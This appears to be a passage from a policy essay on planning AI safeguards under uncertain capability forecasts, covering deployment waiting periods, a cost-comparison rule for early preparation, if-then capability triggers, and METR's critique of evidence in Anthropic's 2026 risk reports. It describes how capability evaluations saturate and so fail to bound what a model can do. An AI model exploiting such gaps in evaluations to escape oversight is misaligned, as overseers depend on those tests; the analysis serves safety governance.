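A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic maintained it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because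 researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

The two sets of estimates agree partly because both use the same group's model, and many of that model's parameters are guesses. The contrast between days and months is more believable than any single figure because it depends on whether research stops or continues. The estimates also don't account for what Anthropic does with the time. Six weeks of extra security work could be valuable even if capabilities arrive only three days later. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and all of these measures are short by that standard.

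### The cost of each mistake

A planner who trusts a trend that then slows will build some safeguards too early. That work may be wasted if the models turn out differently than expected, and people will take the next warning less seriously. The error can be large. Extending the 2018 trend in training compute to 2026 would have overestimated growth more than a thousandfold.

If planners dismiss a trend that then continues, their safeguards will arrive after the models that require them. Specialists made a mistake of this kind in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In August, Anthropic's private estimate of that factor was already close to two.

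A simple rule compares the two errors. Let p be the probability that the trend holds, C the cost of building safeguards that nobody turns out to need yet, and L the harm if they come late. Building early is worthwhile when p · L is greater than (1 − p) · C, or:

p > C / (C + L)

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, a planner should prepare early whenever the trend has more than a 10% chance of holding. A planner can therefore seriously doubt a trend and still have good reason to prepare for it.

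The rule's weakness is that nobody can measure L, so anyone who assumes a large enough value can justify any precaution. Each false alarm also raises C by damaging credibility. The rule is most convincing for cheap preparations, such as writing harder tests or hiring security staff, and least convincing for stopping development, which requires good evidence about both the trend and the danger.

### Ranges and triggers instead of dates

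The AI Futures Project moved its forecast for an AI that can take over coding from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. Within a year, it expected even an AI that could replace researchers to arrive in 2027. A government that had tied its preparations to each published date would have reversed its plans twice in 19 months.

A range is more stable than a single estimate. If the danger level is four times today's horizon, the time left is seven months on the faster trend and 14 on the slower one. Safeguards that take longer than 14 months to build will be late on either trend, so work on them should start at once. Work on those that take less than seven months can wait for more evidence. For anything in between, the decision depends on whether starting too early or too late would do more harm.

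With measured triggers, the planner doesn't have to forecast a date. In an if-then commitment, a company promises that if its models reach a certain capability, it will have certain safeguards in place or stop. If progress slows, the trigger comes later. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, notes that people with very different beliefs about AI progress can accept such commitments. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. A company still needs a growth rate to decide how far below the danger level to set the trigger, because safeguards take time to build.

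Triggers also depend on tests that can detect the capability, and Open Philanthropy warned that evaluations were not on track for this role. METR's TH1.1 suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it could not reliably detect when a model reached a 40-hour trigger. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that models had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests by February 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still called the risk from automated research low in August, but with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated. A safety case needs evidence that a model is no more capable than some limit, but a test the model passes easily shows only that it is at least that capable.

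Companies then have to use weaker evidence. For the February report, Anthropic surveyed its staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It relied mainly on its own tests and on the lack of public reports of the model automating research in a key field. One remedy would be to assume that a model has reached the trigger once a test is saturated, until a harder test shows otherwise. Companies would then have a reason to pay for harder tests in time, though they might also have to act on many false alarms.

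A public trigger also doesn't help outsiders who can't see the measurements. In August they could read that Anthropic's speed-up was below two, but not that its central estimate was just under two. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. But full disclosure might not settle whether a threshold has been crossed. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were still significantly uncertain after seeing it.
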